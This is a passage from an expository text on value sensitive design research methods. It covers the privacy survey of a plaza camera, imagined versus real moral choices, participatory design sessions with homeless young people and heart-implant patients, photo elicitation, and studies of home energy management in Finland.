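At first most people seemed relaxed. 85% circled at least one neutral word and 28% a negative one. 22% called the display a violation of their privacy, and 23% found it troubling. But 55% objected to at least one of the seven displays. The table gives the percentage who marked each display "not all right", with the answers of the people who sat in front of the office screen for comparison:

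| Where the picture would appear | Men in the plaza | Women in the plaza | Men at the screen | Women at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window, same building | 19 | 28 | 0 | 27 |
| Office without a window, same building | 21 | 35 | 0 | 27 |
| One flat half a mile away | 37 | 59 | 0 | 53 |
| One flat in Tokyo | 35 | 57 | 0 | 53 |
| Thousands of local homes | 32 | 52 | 7 | 47 |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 34 | 55 | 7 | 40 |
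| Millions of homes worldwide | 33 | 54 | 0 | 47 |

The seven displays vary distance and audience separately, and the answers show that distance mattered more. Of the respondents, 61% gave the same answer to all seven, usually "all right". Among the other 39%, the main divide was between the building beside the plaza and anywhere else. A bigger audience did not make this group object more, since 80% objected to a single flat nearby but only 66% to thousands of homes in the same city.

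Friedman and colleagues expected the opposite, since people usually judge larger harms more severely. They suggest that when more people are watching, someone is more likely to come and help in an emergency. One interviewee reasoned instead that someone who wants the picture in his own flat probably plans to use it, and that a man who lives nearby could come to the plaza, while a viewer in Tokyo could not. This explanation fits the numbers at least as well, because the nearby flat drew the most objections.

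Each interview took about twenty minutes, repeated most of the survey's questions and asked people to explain their answers. There were four groups, each with fifteen men and fifteen women. One group was in the plaza. The other three sat in the office, where one group watched the screen, another looked out of the real window and imagined a screen, and the third faced a closed curtain and imagined a screen. The difference between watching and being watched appeared only among men, and it comes from comparing fifteen men in the plaza with fifteen at the screen. At most one of the men at the screen objected to any of the seven displays. Friedman and colleagues think that women feel more vulnerable, for example to stalking, and that women keep this in mind even when they are the ones watching.

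People justified "not all right" by appealing to informed consent (38% on average across the displays) more often than to privacy (29%), which a count of privacy complaints would have missed. Many compared the screen with things they already knew. Those who accepted it tended to say that it was like another window, while those who objected said that it let people see much further than a window does. A designer could use these answers, for instance by adding a sign to meet some of the objections about consent, although 36% of the survey respondents who saw a privacy violation said that a sign would not remove it. The percentages for reasons come from small groups, however, and the researchers could not test them for significance.

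The study has other limits. Friedman and colleagues concede that their questions directed people's attention to privacy, so the results may be an upper bound on concern and may understate benefits such as security. Most respondents were young, and all were on a university campus. They answered about twenty years ago, before most people carried a camera everywhere.

The results differed when the study was repeated in Sweden. For *Personlig integritet*, Friedman, Hook and colleagues (2008) collected 350 surveys and 30 interviews on a campus in a large Swedish city, using a similar camera and screen. An early University of Washington announcement, *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006), had described the Swedish pattern as similar to the American one. In the full comparison, women were again generally more concerned than men, though the gap was smaller than in the United States. But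 Swedes overall were substantially more concerned than Americans, so a company that tested such a screen in Seattle and then sold it in Stockholm would have underestimated the objections.

### Abstract words

A question about an abstract value can get the same answer from almost everyone. All thirty people interviewed in the plaza agreed that a handwritten diary is private, but they disagreed about the camera. This problem appears in the data as near-unanimous agreement, or as low consistency between questions that should measure the same value.

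Rewording a question does not always change the answers. Similar shares of passers-by objected to the display in the office whether the question was about a violation of privacy (22%), a troubling practice (23%) or something "not all right" (24% to 28%, depending on the office). Objections were much more common when the question was about a screen in someone's home. This suggests that the situation described matters more than the term used for the value, at least when the question describes a real device.

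The PVQ's portraits are a partial remedy, but their wording creates another problem. Many contain two statements, such as one about what a person finds important and one about what she likes to do, and a respondent may resemble only half of the portrait. *Towards greater validity in Schwartz's portrait values indicator using experimental research* (2016) describes an experiment that split these portraits in two. The statistical tests favoured the split version overall, though their results were mixed, and the non-statistical assessment favoured neither version. A team using the standard portraits could ask a few respondents to explain their answers aloud, to find out which half they were answering.

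### Imagined choices

A resident asked about a sensor that doesn't exist yet has to guess how she would feel about it. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested how well people's answers to imagined moral choices match what they do. At Ghent University, 192 students first rated ten imagined dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several. A week or two later, each student came to a laboratory that contained two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in twenty seconds unless the student pressed a button that sent it to the single mouse. The students did not know that no mouse would be shocked.

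The students' ratings of the imagined dilemmas did not predict who would press the button, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision. Another 83 students only read a description of the mouse experiment and said what they would do. They were twice as likely to spare the single mouse as the students who faced real cages.

The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because rating imagined trains differs in more than one way from making a choice about real mice. The second result compares imagined and real versions of the same choice, but different students made each. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that they had already made such comparisons in 2014 and 2015, and that Bostyn and colleagues had changed the victims to mice and the harm to a shock. None of these studies was about technology.

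The plaza study provides evidence closer to design, because two of its groups only imagined the screen. Men in those groups objected to the displays significantly more often than men who were looking at one. For example, 40% of the men at the window and 47% of those facing the curtain objected to a screen in a nearby flat, compared with none of the men at the screen. Women's answers did not differ significantly between imagining and watching. Imagined answers therefore overstated men's objections but not women's, and the researchers could not have discovered this from the imagined answers alone.

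A team can find this out the same way, by letting some respondents try a mock-up while others only read about it, and comparing their answers. It can also ask what people have already done. Friedman and colleagues treat the difference between what people say and what they do as a question for the empirical investigation. In a survey by Munson and colleagues, 33% of the respondents who wanted restrictions on access to donation records said they were likely to donate less in future, compared with 3% of the others. But the survey did not ask whether anyone had already cut back, and the researchers regard this as a limit on their conclusions.

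Bostyn and colleagues still consider imagined dilemmas valuable for understanding how people think about morality. Similarly, a resident's answer to a description of a fall detector can show which values she thinks are at stake, but it seems to be a poor predictor of whether she will leave the sensor switched on.

### Answers that sound good

People may also say what they think they ought to say. Bostyn suggests in Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018) that this could explain part of the mouse result, since someone who only imagines a decision can choose the most acceptable option without living with the consequences. Students who had pressed the real button often seemed apologetic afterwards. The experiment did not test this interpretation.

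In PVQ data, such answers would probably show up as high scores for admirable values, such as benevolence, and low scores for power. Subtracting a person's mean doesn't remove this pattern, because it corrects only for people who mark everything high. A team can learn more by comparing anonymous answers with answers given to an interviewer. The plaza study found no significant difference between the 750 people who filled in the survey and the 30 who answered the same questions face to face. With only 30 interviews, though, it could have missed a fairly large difference.

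The plaza survey also made it easy to give either answer by offering as many positive words as negative ones and stating both opinions with their reasons. In a nursing home, these precautions may not be enough. A resident who depends on the night nurse may not want to say that the nurse's screen feels intrusive, either to the nurse or to anyone who might talk to the nurse. Someone from outside the home should collect the answers, and the staff should see only totals.

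### Priorities that change with the setting

Schwartz's theory treats value priorities as stable across situations, so one set of PVQ scores should describe a person at home, at work and in hospital. *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* (De Wet et al., 2019) tested this with 52 sociology students at a university in Austria and 61 at one in South Africa. The students filled in the usual PVQ, then filled it in again with their family and home in mind. Two weeks later they filled it in a third time, thinking of the university.

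The students seemed to have one common set of values, but the setting they were thinking about somewhat influenced how they prioritized them. The evidence is limited because the samples were small and the settings always came in the same order. People's answers also vary a little from week to week, so some of the difference between home and university may have nothing to do with the setting. A stronger study would shuffle the settings and have some students answer twice about the same one, to measure how much their scores change when the setting doesn't.

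Naming the setting in the question addresses this problem. Residents could answer once about their own bedroom and once about the dining room, and a few could answer twice about the bedroom to show how much answers change when the room stays the same. If the ranking of values differs more between the rooms than between the two bedroom answers, each room needs its own estimate. Otherwise, one questionnaire may be enough for both.

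## Work with stakeholders in design sessions

A resident who fills in a questionnaire about the fall detector can only judge the device the researcher describes. If she rates the bathroom sensor 2 out of 5, the researcher learns that she dislikes it, but not what she would accept instead. In a design session, she could take a drawing of her room, cross out the sensor and add an alarm cord next to the shower. This would show that she prefers to call for help herself, even though she couldn't pull the cord if she were unconscious.

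In participatory design sessions, researchers learn what participants value by looking at what they make, change and reject. But crossing out a sensor in a design can be as ambiguous as unplugging a real one, so VSD researchers combine design activities with stories, captions or conversation.

### Scandinavian origins

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers helped trade unions influence the computer systems that employers were bringing into workplaces. In the best-known project, UTOPIA, which started in 1981, researchers and newspaper typographers built mock-ups from materials such as cardboard and plywood, and acted out how they would lay out pages on a computer. This let typographers who couldn't read a technical specification show where the new system would get in the way of their craft.

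The design researchers Ole Iversen, Kim Halskov and Tuck Leong argued in 2010 that participants discover, discuss and sometimes revise their values as they work with designers and each other, rather than arriving with finished values for a designer to collect.

If they are right, estimation becomes harder. Suppose a resident arrives with no opinion on whether her son should see the alarm, and leaves strongly opposed. She may have worked out what she cares about, or adopted the view of the most persuasive person in the session. A team can ask her the same question before the session, right after it and a few weeks later. If she still gives the new answer and can explain it in her own words, she probably worked it out for herself.

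### Stories and maps

A value scenario is a short story about people living with a technology. Designers have long written scenarios about a user completing a task. Value scenarios also cover indirect stakeholders, the values at stake, and what happens once many people have used the technology for years. For example, a story about a daughter who has checked the fall detector's screen every hour for three years might have alerted the developers to her burden.

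Friedman and colleagues describe two ways to use these stories. Researchers can write them before meeting any stakeholders, to work out which problems to ask about. They can also give participants a pen, paper and a prompt, then analyse the resulting stories for what the writers consider important.

Participants can draw value sketches. In a project on web browsers, people sketched what they understood by a secure connection. One person drew encryption protecting information as it crosses the internet, while another drew a box around a particular place on the web. Both might say in a survey that they value security, but they expect different kinds of protection.

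In *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones*, Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues (2011) used both methods in Seattle's University District. The 43 participants were 19 homeless young people aged 19 to 32, four staff members of service agencies, two university police officers and 18 community members. The researchers left "safety" undefined to find out what it meant to the participants.

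Participants first marked safe places in green and unsafe places in red on a large map of the neighbourhood. The researchers analysed a daytime map and a night map from everyone except the community members, 50 maps in all. Participants next completed a three-page survey, mostly about phone use. They then wrote a story, real or invented, about how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless young person safe, and a discussion followed.

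The young people marked service agencies 32 times, 28 of those times as safe. They marked bars eight times, always as unsafe. They marked the university campus on seven maps, and as unsafe on six of them. They coloured 42% of the places on their night maps red, compared with 29% on their daytime maps, but this difference was not statistically significant.

In about half of the 43 stories, something goes wrong and the main character phones for help. Some of the other stories would have been hard to predict. One young woman wrote that a "weirdo" is less likely to pick up a hitchhiker who is holding a phone to her ear. The phone could protect her even with a flat battery, since the driver only has to see it. One young man wanted to record police officers who harassed him. Another warned that someone who reports a crime to the police might get beaten up later for "snitching". The researchers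 drew several design ideas from the stories and discussions, including a way to call for help without anyone nearby noticing.

The maps alone would have been misleading. The young people wrote nothing positive about the police on the maps, but in the stories and discussions they said they would call the police in some emergencies. All five young women marked service agencies as safe, then complained in the discussion about things particular staff members had done.

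Safety was also a risky topic. "Letting people know where I feel safe, makes me feel less safe," one young person said. The researchers had therefore let participants leave marks unlabelled and invent their stories. Three people marked ordinary places without saying why. One wrote a fairy tale in which three little pigs use phones to warn each other about a big bad wolf, which the researchers took to be the police. Because participants could invent stories, a researcher can't tell which events happened. She can still learn what people fear, but she can't reliably estimate how often they face it.

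The study was much better at identifying values than at estimating them. Two people independently classified the maps and stories using the same written categories, and they agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.8 for both). The categories for the stories covered the situation, the purpose of using the phone, its features and whose safety was at stake. Counts of these categories show how people imagine using a phone, but not how much privacy any one person would give up for safety.

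### Prompts that make people revise a design

Participants may settle on their first idea, or have trouble thinking beyond their own use of a product. VSD researchers developed a set of 32 Envisioning Cards to widen the discussion. Each has a title and a picture on the front, and a theme and a short design activity on the back. The cards cover four topics: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when a technology becomes widespread). A group picks a card, does the activity and writes down any problem it finds or change it makes. A card about time might lead a nursing-home group to ask what should happen if a resident agrees to a sensor and later develops dementia.

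Woelfer (2015), in *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design*, describes a version that doesn't need a group. Homeless young people filled in a sheet of questions based on the cards, then made a drawing and wrote a story about music in their lives. The project produced 129 drawings and stories. In one story, outreach workers give a music player to a young man who has just lost his mother and his home. A song motivates him to walk to a service agency and ask for a counsellor. A questionnaire asking him to rate the importance of music would not have shown how it helped him seek support.

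The value sensitive action-reflection model uses such prompts to get people to revise a design. Daisy Yoo, Alina Huldtgren and colleagues introduced it in 2013, in a project that continued the Seattle work on phones and safety. According to Friedman and colleagues, the participants were homeless young people, service providers and police officers, who built their ideas for phones out of paper and clay. A session goes like this:

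1. Participants make a first design.
2. The moderator introduces a prompt, which can come from a stakeholder (such as a story that a homeless young person wrote) or from the designers (such as an Envisioning Card).
3. Participants revise the design if they think the prompt requires it.
4. The moderator repeats the last two steps with another prompt.

UXP2's *Value Sensitive Action-Reflection Model*, a short guide for practitioners, recommends a team of at least four and adds a final step in which participants demonstrate and reflect on their prototypes.

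The stories from the 2011 study served as prompts in 2013. Suppose a participant has built a phone with a hidden panic button, then reads about the hitchhiker who is safer because drivers can see her phone. He has to decide whether the phone should be hidden, visible, or usable both ways. If he keeps the button hidden and explains that being seen with a phone gets people beaten up, the researcher learns which danger worries him more.

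For estimating values, the successive versions of a design are more useful than the final one. A resident who draws a detector without a camera shows that she prefers privacy when nothing else is at stake. If she then reads about a woman who lay on the floor for three hours and still leaves the camera out, she shows that she prefers privacy even when she knows the risk. If she adds a camera that only switches on after a fall, she shows roughly when she would give up some privacy for safety. The instruction to revise only "if needed" is important because a participant who thinks she has to change something will make a change that reveals little about her values.

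### Mock-ups of security for heart implants

A mock-up is a rough physical model of something that doesn't exist yet. Researchers show it to people, explain how it would work, and ask what they like and dislike about it. People rate each design and give their reasons. Some researchers have shown people videos of prototypes instead.

*Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) used mock-ups to study a conflict between security and safety. Doctors can adjust some heart implants by radio. In 2008, researchers showed that an attacker with cheap, home-made equipment could change the settings of one defibrillator or make it deliver a large shock. A password would keep attackers out, but it could also lock out emergency room staff who need to switch the device off before an operation.

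The researchers interviewed patients at a Boston clinic and analysed 13 of the interviews. The patients' average age was 68. Each patient saw eight mock-ups, then said which ones they liked, which they disliked and which they would choose. The table shows the answers of the 11 patients whose responses the researchers could classify:

| Mock-up | How it would work | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
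|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet | Has the password engraved on the back | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Visible tattoo | Shows the password as a barcode on the skin | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Ultraviolet tattoo | Shows the same barcode only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain wristband | Blocks strangers until someone takes it off | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Emergency wristband | Also calls for help in a cardiac emergency and warns of strong magnets | 5 | 3 | 3 |
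| Custom wristband | Also has a function the patient picks, such as a watch | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Emergency-sensing implant | Opens access when it detects an emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Proximity device | Gives access to staff who hold it against the patient's body | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Comparing the three wristbands is the most informative because they all protect the implant in the same way. Nobody liked the plain one, but five patients liked the one that also called for help. The difference in ratings was statistically significant despite the small sample. So some patients would wear a wristband for added safety, but not for security alone. Letting them choose an extra function made little difference.

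Some of the patients' reasons reflected values that a designer might not have thought to ask about. One Jewish patient said that "a tattoo on the arm to me means a concentration camp". Another refused the wristband because it would show people that there was something wrong with her. Some objected to the emergency-sensing implant because it would open access without telling them. Friedman and Kahn's list of twelve values would have covered the objection to the implant under autonomy or informed consent, but it has no obvious place for the objection to the tattoo.

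The interviews also included direct questions, but the answers alone could have led a manufacturer to conclude wrongly that patients don't care about security. Ten of the 12 patients with a usable answer were not worried that someone might change their implant's settings without permission. Yet seven of nine agreed that something should be done to protect future implants, and patients' responses to the mock-ups showed that they cared a great deal about how it was done.

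No single design suited everyone, so the researchers looked for a combination. They used a version of value dams and flows, a rule that drops options some people strongly oppose and then favours those that many like. Given a choice of the proximity device, the emergency wristband and the ultraviolet tattoo, nine of the 11 patients would have had an option they liked, while the other two liked none of the eight designs.

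The exact ranking of the designs means little, because replacing one or two of the 11 patients could have reversed it. The patients also judged designs rather than making them, apart from suggesting functions for the custom wristband. This made their answers easy to compare, but gave them little chance to propose designs beyond the original eight.

### Parents and teenagers change roles

In *Parenting from the Pocket*, Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010) studied phones and other devices that parents use to keep track of teenagers. People usually think about a technology from their own position, but the researchers asked participants to consider it from two.

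The researchers began by writing three value scenarios. In one, Naomi is afraid that strangers are following her at night. In another, Ben catches his father tracking him through his phone. In the third, a camera in Tiffany's car records a sensitive image. Monitoring might help in the first scenario, but it causes harm in the other two.

The researchers then interviewed nine teenagers and their parents, 18 people in all. Participants answered first as direct stakeholders and then as indirect ones. A parent, for example, imagined using a monitoring app with her own teenager, and then imagined that the parent of her teenager's friend was using it. She may want to know where her teenager is but feel differently when another family's app reveals it.

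The interviewers asked when an app should share information, and varied the kind of information, who would receive it, and whether the teenager would know. Answers differed significantly between information about a teenager's inner state, such as mood, and external facts, such as location. They also differed between emergencies and ordinary situations, and depended on whether people received a notification. The researchers concluded that an app should protect a teenager's information strongly in everyday life but share it immediately in an emergency. They also told designers to consider teenagers in abusive homes, where the parent who receives an alert may be the abuser.

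Switching roles is an easy way to make people think about indirect stakeholders, but the mother is still guessing how she would feel. She has also just answered as a user of the app, which may influence her answers as an indirect stakeholder. A team could reverse the order for half of the participants, and should still interview some families who have been indirect stakeholders themselves.

A more recent app, CO-oPS, lets parents and teenagers see which apps are on each other's phones and what those apps have permission to do. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025) describes a laboratory study of it with 19 parent-teen pairs. Parents and teenagers valued this transparency, but teenagers showed little interest in their parents' phone security. Both groups also had concerns about a feature that let them hide apps from each other.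 The designers had added it to protect privacy, so asking people only whether they valued privacy would probably not have revealed these concerns.

### Adding a questionnaire

A questionnaire can supply facts about the participants that their designs don't show. In the Seattle study, the survey showed that 11 of the 19 homeless young people owned a phone and another five had owned one before, so the stories came mostly from people who had owned one. All five women owned a phone, compared with 43% of the men, so a safety feature that required one would have reached fewer of the men. The stories supplied ideas that a survey writer would probably not have listed as options, such as the visible phone and the silent call for help.

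A questionnaire can also test a design on people who had no part in making it. *Homeless Young People, Jobs, and a Future Vision* did this with the Job Co-op, a proposed service to match homeless people aged up to 30 with jobs and sponsors. At a street fair, the researchers used a carnival wheel showing barriers and solutions related to homelessness to start conversations. They explained the service with a storyboard and collected 71 questionnaires. The storyboard gave respondents something specific to react to, and the questionnaire reached more people than a typical workshop. But the respondents were neighbours and other community members, so their approval couldn't show that homeless people would want the service.

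For the fall detector, a team could use one questionnaire before the design sessions and another after them. The first would help the team invite residents with different views, including some who refuse all sensors. If participants then suggested a cord beside the shower, the team could use the second to ask residents who weren't there to choose between the cord and the sensor. If only the participants prefer the cord, they may like it because they enjoyed designing it.

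### Power and steering

In a joint session about the fall detector, a resident may stop voicing her objection once the manager has praised the sensor, and the finished design will then seem to have everyone's agreement. To notice this, the team can have everyone sketch alone first and compare the sketches with the group's design. If the ideas left out all came from residents, the design probably reflects the manager's values more than the residents'.

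Woelfer and colleagues met separately with homeless young people, in one group of men and one of women, and interviewed agency staff and police officers at their workplaces. Participants made their maps and wrote their stories before the discussion. Separate sessions make it easier to criticise the police or the agencies, but the groups can't negotiate with each other. A team that needs a compromise can start with separate sessions and then hold a joint one, where someone without authority over the residents presents their designs. Friedman and colleagues add that a project's explicit commitments help less powerful people, since a resident who objects to a camera can appeal to those commitments.

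Power also affects whether a study happens. Woelfer needed permission from the agencies to work with homeless young people, but nobody required her to get permission from the young people. She therefore had agency staff present her proposed studies to elected youth councils, which voted on them in meetings she wasn't allowed to attend. The councils approved every study, and the young people said they appreciated being consulted. The vote reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it, because the young people still depended on the agencies whose staff presented the studies.

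A moderator can steer a session without meaning to, especially in the action-reflection model, where prompts are supposed to change people's designs. Participants will tend to design safer detectors after a story about a fall and more private ones after a story about a spying son. The team should save every version of a design with the exact prompt that preceded it. It can also vary the order of the prompts between groups. If each group's final design follows whichever story it read last, the designs reflect the stories more than the participants' values.

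Some of Denning and colleagues had helped develop the wristband, so they had a particular reason to worry about steering patients. They had called it the "Cloaker" in earlier work, but used the neutral name "wristband system" with patients. They also varied the order in which patients saw the categories of mock-ups, and showed wristbands in two styles so that patients would think about the idea rather than the object. Even so, some patients reacted to how the mock-ups looked. Rough mock-ups may help, because people can see that the design is unfinished and may feel freer to criticise it.

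### People who are missing or whom others speak for

Design sessions take hours, so they attract people who have time and are easy to reach. In Seattle, service agencies recruited the homeless young people and hosted the sessions at a drop-in centre. Young people who avoid such agencies because they feel unsafe in them were unlikely to take part, which may be one reason why 28 of the 32 marks on service agencies were green. The heart patients all attended one hospital's clinic, and the youngest was 41, so the study can't show what a twenty-year-old would think of a tattoo. In the study of monitoring apps, a parent and teenager from the same family both had to agree to take part, which probably excluded many of the families with the worst conflicts.

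A team can check for missing stakeholders by comparing its participants with its stakeholder analysis, and writing down who is missing and how their answers might differ. It can then recruit them another way. At the nursing home, the team could visit residents who never come to group activities, or hold a short session in a resident's room. Paying people for their time also helps. The homeless participants in Seattle each received a $25 gift card.

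Some people still can't take part, and those who speak for them can misjudge what they want. When Denning and colleagues discussed lost passwords with other security researchers, several suggested tattooing heart patients with their passwords. This was a sensible answer to the technical problem, but six of the 11 patients disliked it, more than disliked any other design. Denning and colleagues had suspected that patients would dislike the tattoo and included it to find out.

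Designers can also speak for stakeholders when they write up a study, by choosing whose remarks to report and interpreting them. Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, called on VSD researchers to be open about their own values and to give participants a stronger voice in publications. If a paper on a design session says that residents "valued autonomy" but includes none of their words or drawings, readers can't tell whether the residents would agree with that description.

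Borning and Muller also raised the problem of quoting people without their permission, and suggested that participants could knowingly create documents for others to read. Woelfer applied this idea in her project on music, where young people gave explicit permission for her to use their drawings and stories in research and public exhibitions. Some of them helped present the exhibition, which thousands of people in the United States and Canada have seen. A nursing home could do something similar on a small scale by letting residents write the captions for their own designs and asking them to correct the team's interpretation before anyone builds the detector.

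## Place the question in a real situation with photographs and video

A photograph of a familiar place can remind people of details that they don't think of when asked a general question. A nursing-home resident will probably say yes if an interviewer asks whether privacy matters to her. If she then sees a photograph of her own bathroom door, she may add that the lock sticks and that she washes early because the morning nurse doesn't knock.

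Researchers call an interview that uses pictures in this way photo elicitation. In *Talking about pictures*, the sociologist Harper (2002) defines it as putting a photograph into a research interview, and adds that a painting, cartoon or billboard could serve the same purpose. Harper thinks pictures produce more information, and a different kind. One reason he suggests is that the brain regions that process images evolved earlier than those that process words. This argument is weak, because nobody can infer from the age of a brain region what a person will tell an interviewer, and the results of actual interviews are better evidence.

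### What a picture adds to an interview

In the mid-1950s, the photographer John Collier belonged to a Cornell University team that studied mental health in changing communities in Canada's Maritime Provinces. The researchers first used his photographs to agree on how to classify the quality of local housing, which they couldn't do until they were all looking at the same houses.

They then wanted to know how families were coping with new factory jobs and with neighbours of other ethnic backgrounds. They had learned little from surveys and in-depth interviews, so they showed the families photographs of their old and new surroundings. They also interviewed the same families without photographs, to compare the two methods.

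Harper reports Collier's conclusion that interviews with photographs were longer than those without, and that their material was "precise and at times even encyclopedic". Collier also concluded that the pictures helped people remember, drew out emotional statements and kept people from tiring. Without pictures, the conversation rambled and seemed to vary with the person's mood.

The comparison also showed a drawback of using pictures. Collier described the interviews without pictures as freer in association, and found that what people said in the interviews with pictures varied with what the pictures showed. If he had brought only photographs of factories, people would presumably have talked mostly about factories. A team that is still looking for values it hasn't thought of may want to include some interviews without pictures.

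Pictures are especially useful for learning about things an interviewer wouldn't think to ask about. After a regular interview, the anthropologist Fadwa el Guindi, working in Latin America, showed a man her slides of local rituals without any fixed questions. He pointed to two stones on a shrine and explained that they were sacred. El Guindi had little reason to suspect this, because she had often seen the village caretakers use those stones to pound down the earth on a grave.

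Paolo Chiozzi had a similar experience in a rural Italian community. Someone whose house had been bombed in the Second World War had told him things only in fragments. When Chiozzi brought out a book of early twentieth-century photographs of the town, he was suddenly "overwhelmed with information". He attributed the earlier reticence to a lack of involvement rather than distrust. In both cases the pictures came after other conversations, so growing familiarity may explain part of the effect.

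A remark about a picture can also show where two values conflict. Steiger photographed and interviewed Swiss families with a first child. One picture shows a mother who has brought her small son to work. She explains that this was easier before he could walk, and that now "I always hope that the telephone won't ring." If a questionnaire had asked her to rate work and family, she might well have given both the top mark. Her remark shows that she can't attend to both when the phone rings, a problem that someone designing her office's phone system could address.

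Seeing a situation may change people's judgement of it as well as prompt memories. In the plaza camera study, men who only imagined the screen objected more often than men who were looking at one.

### Who supplies the picture

A researcher can bring the photographs or ask participants to take them. Harper has suggested treating photo elicitation as a dialogue based on the authority of the person interviewed rather than the researcher's. This approach fits best when participants take the photographs. If a resident hands over a picture of an empty chair by a window, the researcher has to ask what it means, because the resident chose the subject and is the expert on it.

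People don't need to be good photographers to do this. For a dissertation on a rural school and its community, Sampson-Cordle had teachers, students and other local people photograph their worlds with cheap automatic cameras. They wrote comments on their pictures, discussed them in interviews, and combined pictures and text into essays.

Sampson-Cordle had first taken her own photographs of the community in several pilot studies, to uncover any biases from her years as a rural educator. A VSD team could do the same by having each member photograph whatever she expects the fall detector to affect before the residents get their cameras. If the team photographs bathrooms and beds, and the residents photograph the garden and the front door, the team has been thinking too narrowly about where people want to be safe.

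But participants' photographs are hard to compare. If one resident photographs her cat and another photographs the lift, the researcher can't count how many people share a concern that only one of them had a chance to discuss. Participants also can't photograph a detector that doesn't exist yet, and few would photograph themselves on the floor at three in the morning.

If the researcher supplies the pictures, every resident and nurse can react to the same corridor, and the team can count and compare their answers. But the researcher has then decided what the interview is about, and has made smaller decisions that participants may not notice. Harper points out that even a plain inventory of objects reflects the photographer's choices about framing and exposure. Steiger deliberately took some pictures from a child's perspective, which helps viewers imagine a toddler's world. Similarly, a sensor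 photographed from a pillow could look more threatening than the same sensor from the doorway.

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche wanted field work to come before any list of values, and they used pictures in three studies. In one, homeless people took the photographs. In another, the researchers chose photographs in advance to discuss radio-frequency tags, small chips that a scanner can identify from a distance. Participants would have had trouble supplying these pictures because the tags are easy to overlook. In the third, people looked through a scrapbook of old household advertisements.

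These procedures differ in how freely participants can depart from what the researchers expect. A homeless man with a camera can photograph a dog, a bus shelter or a friend. If he says the friend keeps him going, a researcher using Friedman and Kahn's twelve values would have to classify this as human welfare, because the list doesn't include friendship. Someone shown a picture of a radio tag will mostly talk about tags, and is more likely to raise a value already on the list, such as privacy.

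The scrapbook falls somewhere in between, because researchers choose the advertisements and participants supply the memories. A picture of an early washing machine might remind one woman of sore hands and another of afternoons with her sisters. A designer could learn from the second woman that a labour-saving machine also removed something she enjoyed. This only works if people remember the period. Harper advises that photographs meant to prompt such memories be no more than sixty or perhaps seventy years old.

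A team can also give participants a short list of subjects. For example, it could ask every resident for one picture of a place where she feels safe, one of a place where she doesn't want company, and one of anything she chooses. The team can compare the first two pictures across residents, although it chose those topics itself.

### Energy use in Finnish homes

Home visits go a step further because the participant can point at the real thing. In *User values of smart home energy management system*, Tuomela, Iivari and Svento (2019) used sensory ethnography in the empirical investigation of a VSD project on systems that control a home's heating and can shift electricity use to cheaper hours. Sensory ethnographers pay attention to what people see, hear, smell and feel in a place, as well as what they say about it. The sample was 28 families, including new, potential and experienced users.

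Liscio and colleagues cite this project as an example of using videos to place value estimation in a design context. Video has a longer history in sensory ethnography. Pink and Leder Mackley (2012), in *Video and a Sense of the Invisible*, used it to study parts of domestic life that usually go unnoticed, including energy use. Pink, Leder Mackley and colleagues, in *Applying the Lens of Sensory Ethnography to Sustainable HCI*, apply this approach to the design of sustainable technology.

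It matters whose life a video shows. If a researcher films a woman adjusting her thermostat and then watches the recording with her, she can explain her habits and correct the researcher's interpretation. She could correct much less in a manufacturer's clip of a system running smoothly in a stranger's house. Harper describes an early case from Bali, where Linda Connor, Patsy Asch and Tim Asch filmed the healer Jero Tapakan and later filmed her reaction to the footage. In the second film, she asserts her own account of herself against the one in the first.

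The Finnish families linked the technology to saving money, environmental sustainability, comfort and security. Some users also valued stimulation, creativity and autonomy, and Tuomela and colleagues found that these could conflict with the values of other family members and with those built into the systems. Someone who enjoys experimenting with the settings may annoy a partner who just wants a warm bathroom, and may also dislike a system that makes every decision automatically. Friedman and Kahn's list contains autonomy and environmental sustainability, but not comfort, stimulation or creativity. A questionnaire that one person fills in for the household would probably miss conflicts between family members.

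*Drivers and Barriers to the Adoption of Smart Home Energy Management Systems* (Tuomela, Iivari and Svento, 2021) gives more detail about what are almost certainly the same 28 households. Eleven had just decided to adopt a system, nine had considered one and declined, and eight had used one for two to four years. Most lived in northern Finland. The researchers held nearly all the interviews in people's homes in autumn 2018, and asked new users to demonstrate how they entered their settings.

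The three groups valued different things. All eight experienced users said the system kept the temperature steadier, which had somewhat surprised them. The new and prospective users didn't mention a more comfortable home as a reason to buy the system. All 11 new users and eight of the nine prospective users wanted to monitor their energy use, but only two experienced users named this as a motive, and few had continued monitoring.

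So an interview before installation would have underestimated the importance of comfort and overestimated the appeal of energy charts. A photograph or video might not have corrected this, because steady warmth doesn't show up in a picture. However, the groups were different people, and the experienced users were recalling their views from years earlier. The project also paid half the price of each new system, and most of the new and prospective users had come to an event about it, so they were probably more interested in energy than their neighbours.

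Values also varied within a single house. *Warmth is more than temperature, it is a feeling* (Tuomela, Iivari and Svento, 2020) used quotations and mental maps from 21 families to study how a home feels to the people in it. The families negotiated warmth among themselves. They would not compromise on comfort at the centre of the home, but there was room to save energy elsewhere. A household that ranks comfort above savings might still agree to a cold hallway.

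According to *Smart home energy technologies*, the University of Oulu's summary of Tuomela's dissertation, users mainly wanted to save money. The environment came second, followed by comfort, security and curiosity about new technology. This was the order for the users as a group, but some homes put comfort first.

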